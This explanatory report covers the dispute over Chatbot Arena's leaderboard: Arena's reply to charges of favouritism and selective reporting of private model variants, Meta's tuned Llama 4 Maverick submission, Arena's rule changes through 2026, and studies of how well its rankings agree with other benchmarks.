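In its response, Arena said its policy had covered pre-release testing since March 2024 and any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It said larger companies submitted more because they built more models. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, including ones that interpret images, two to three times as many as it had for OpenAI or xAI. These points weaken the charge of favouritism but don't answer the charge of selective reporting, since Arena also said it had always published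 results only for publicly available models.

Arena was right that the 100-point figure came from an arbitrary choice of spread. It estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain would shrink to zero as new votes arrived. Sampling arithmetic gives a similar figure of about 14 points for 50 identical variants. An 11-point lead means winning about 52% of decisive votes. But Arena's estimate covers only gains from luck, and it attributed any larger gain to "substantial model improvements", which assumes that whatever voters prefer is better.

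It also objected, fairly, that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and no human votes, so the large gain from training on Arena data may not carry over to the leaderboard.

Some of the dispute was about which models count as open. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models' share of the data and gave 40.9% instead. The available version of the study reports 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for other models with downloadable weights, a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

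### The Llama 4 submission

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and advertised a high Arena rating for Maverick, one of its models. The rating belonged to "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a version Meta had tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. The Decoder reported that the experimental version ranked second, or fifth with style control, while the downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

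In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made clear that it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference". They released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and promised to tighten their rules. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules didn't expressly forbid customized versions. Meta told reporters that it experimented with many variants.

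Style control moved the experimental model down only three places, so length and formatting explained little of its advantage over the public version. It may have gained from features that the control missed, or it may have been better at conversation. Independent tests suggest that second place was misleading for anyone planning to use the public version. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks that version 15th of the 101 models the research institute tracked at the time. The study of private variants was done without access to their scores, so nobody outside Meta and Arena knows how much picking the best of 27 variants contributed to the experimental model's rank.

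### The rules in 2026

Arena first promised to label a score provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The rule it adopted in September 2025 covers every model that a developer first tested anonymously, but calls the score preliminary only until the model has "enough" fresh votes (LMArena, 2025).

By April 2026 the rules also addressed the Llama 4 problem. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) lets a developer list a model shortly before its public release if the developer confirms in writing that the listed and public versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

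Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the version in force in October 2026, keeps these requirements. The table compares it with the changes Singh and colleagues recommended.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Rules in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including private variants | Arena shares private results only with the developer |
| Set a limit on private variants | Several allowed, with no stated number |
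| Retire open and proprietary models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Show models to voters more evenly | Usually equal chances, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Public list |

Arena has mostly tried to improve the measure. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records filters for users with abnormal voting patterns and for prompts that ask a model to reveal its identity. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from comparisons inside ordinary chats and corrected for a bias towards the answer on the left.

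In June Arena added a leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. The leaderboard relies on users' behaviour as well as votes. One measure originally recorded whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. A model that made more mistakes had more chances to score, so in September Arena changed the measure to reward getting things right the first time.

### Do the rankings track quality better?

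No study seems to have compared the leaderboard's agreement with independent tests before and after these changes. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the platform's founding paper, reported good agreement between visitors' votes and experts' votes, but it came out before most of the tuning described here.

The closest recent evidence comes from *RSI Arena* (2026), which compared human ratings of ten models in a separate, much smaller arena with the models' progress on benchmarks. The correlation was 0.73 without style control and 0.72 with it, so the control brought the ratings no closer to the benchmarks. It also lowered the correlation between answer length and rating only from 0.78 to 0.72. Some of the remaining correlation may reflect real quality, and ten models are too few to detect a modest improvement.

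The result also depends on the choice of benchmark. The correlation was 0.95 with a benchmark in which an AI judge rates chat answers, but 0.10 and −0.30 with two mathematics competitions. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) compared AI judges' rankings with Arena's and found an average Kendall's tau of 0.48, meaning that the two rankings put about 74% of pairs of models in the same order. AI judges have their own stylistic biases, so closer agreement with them wouldn't necessarily mean that Arena's ratings had become more accurate.
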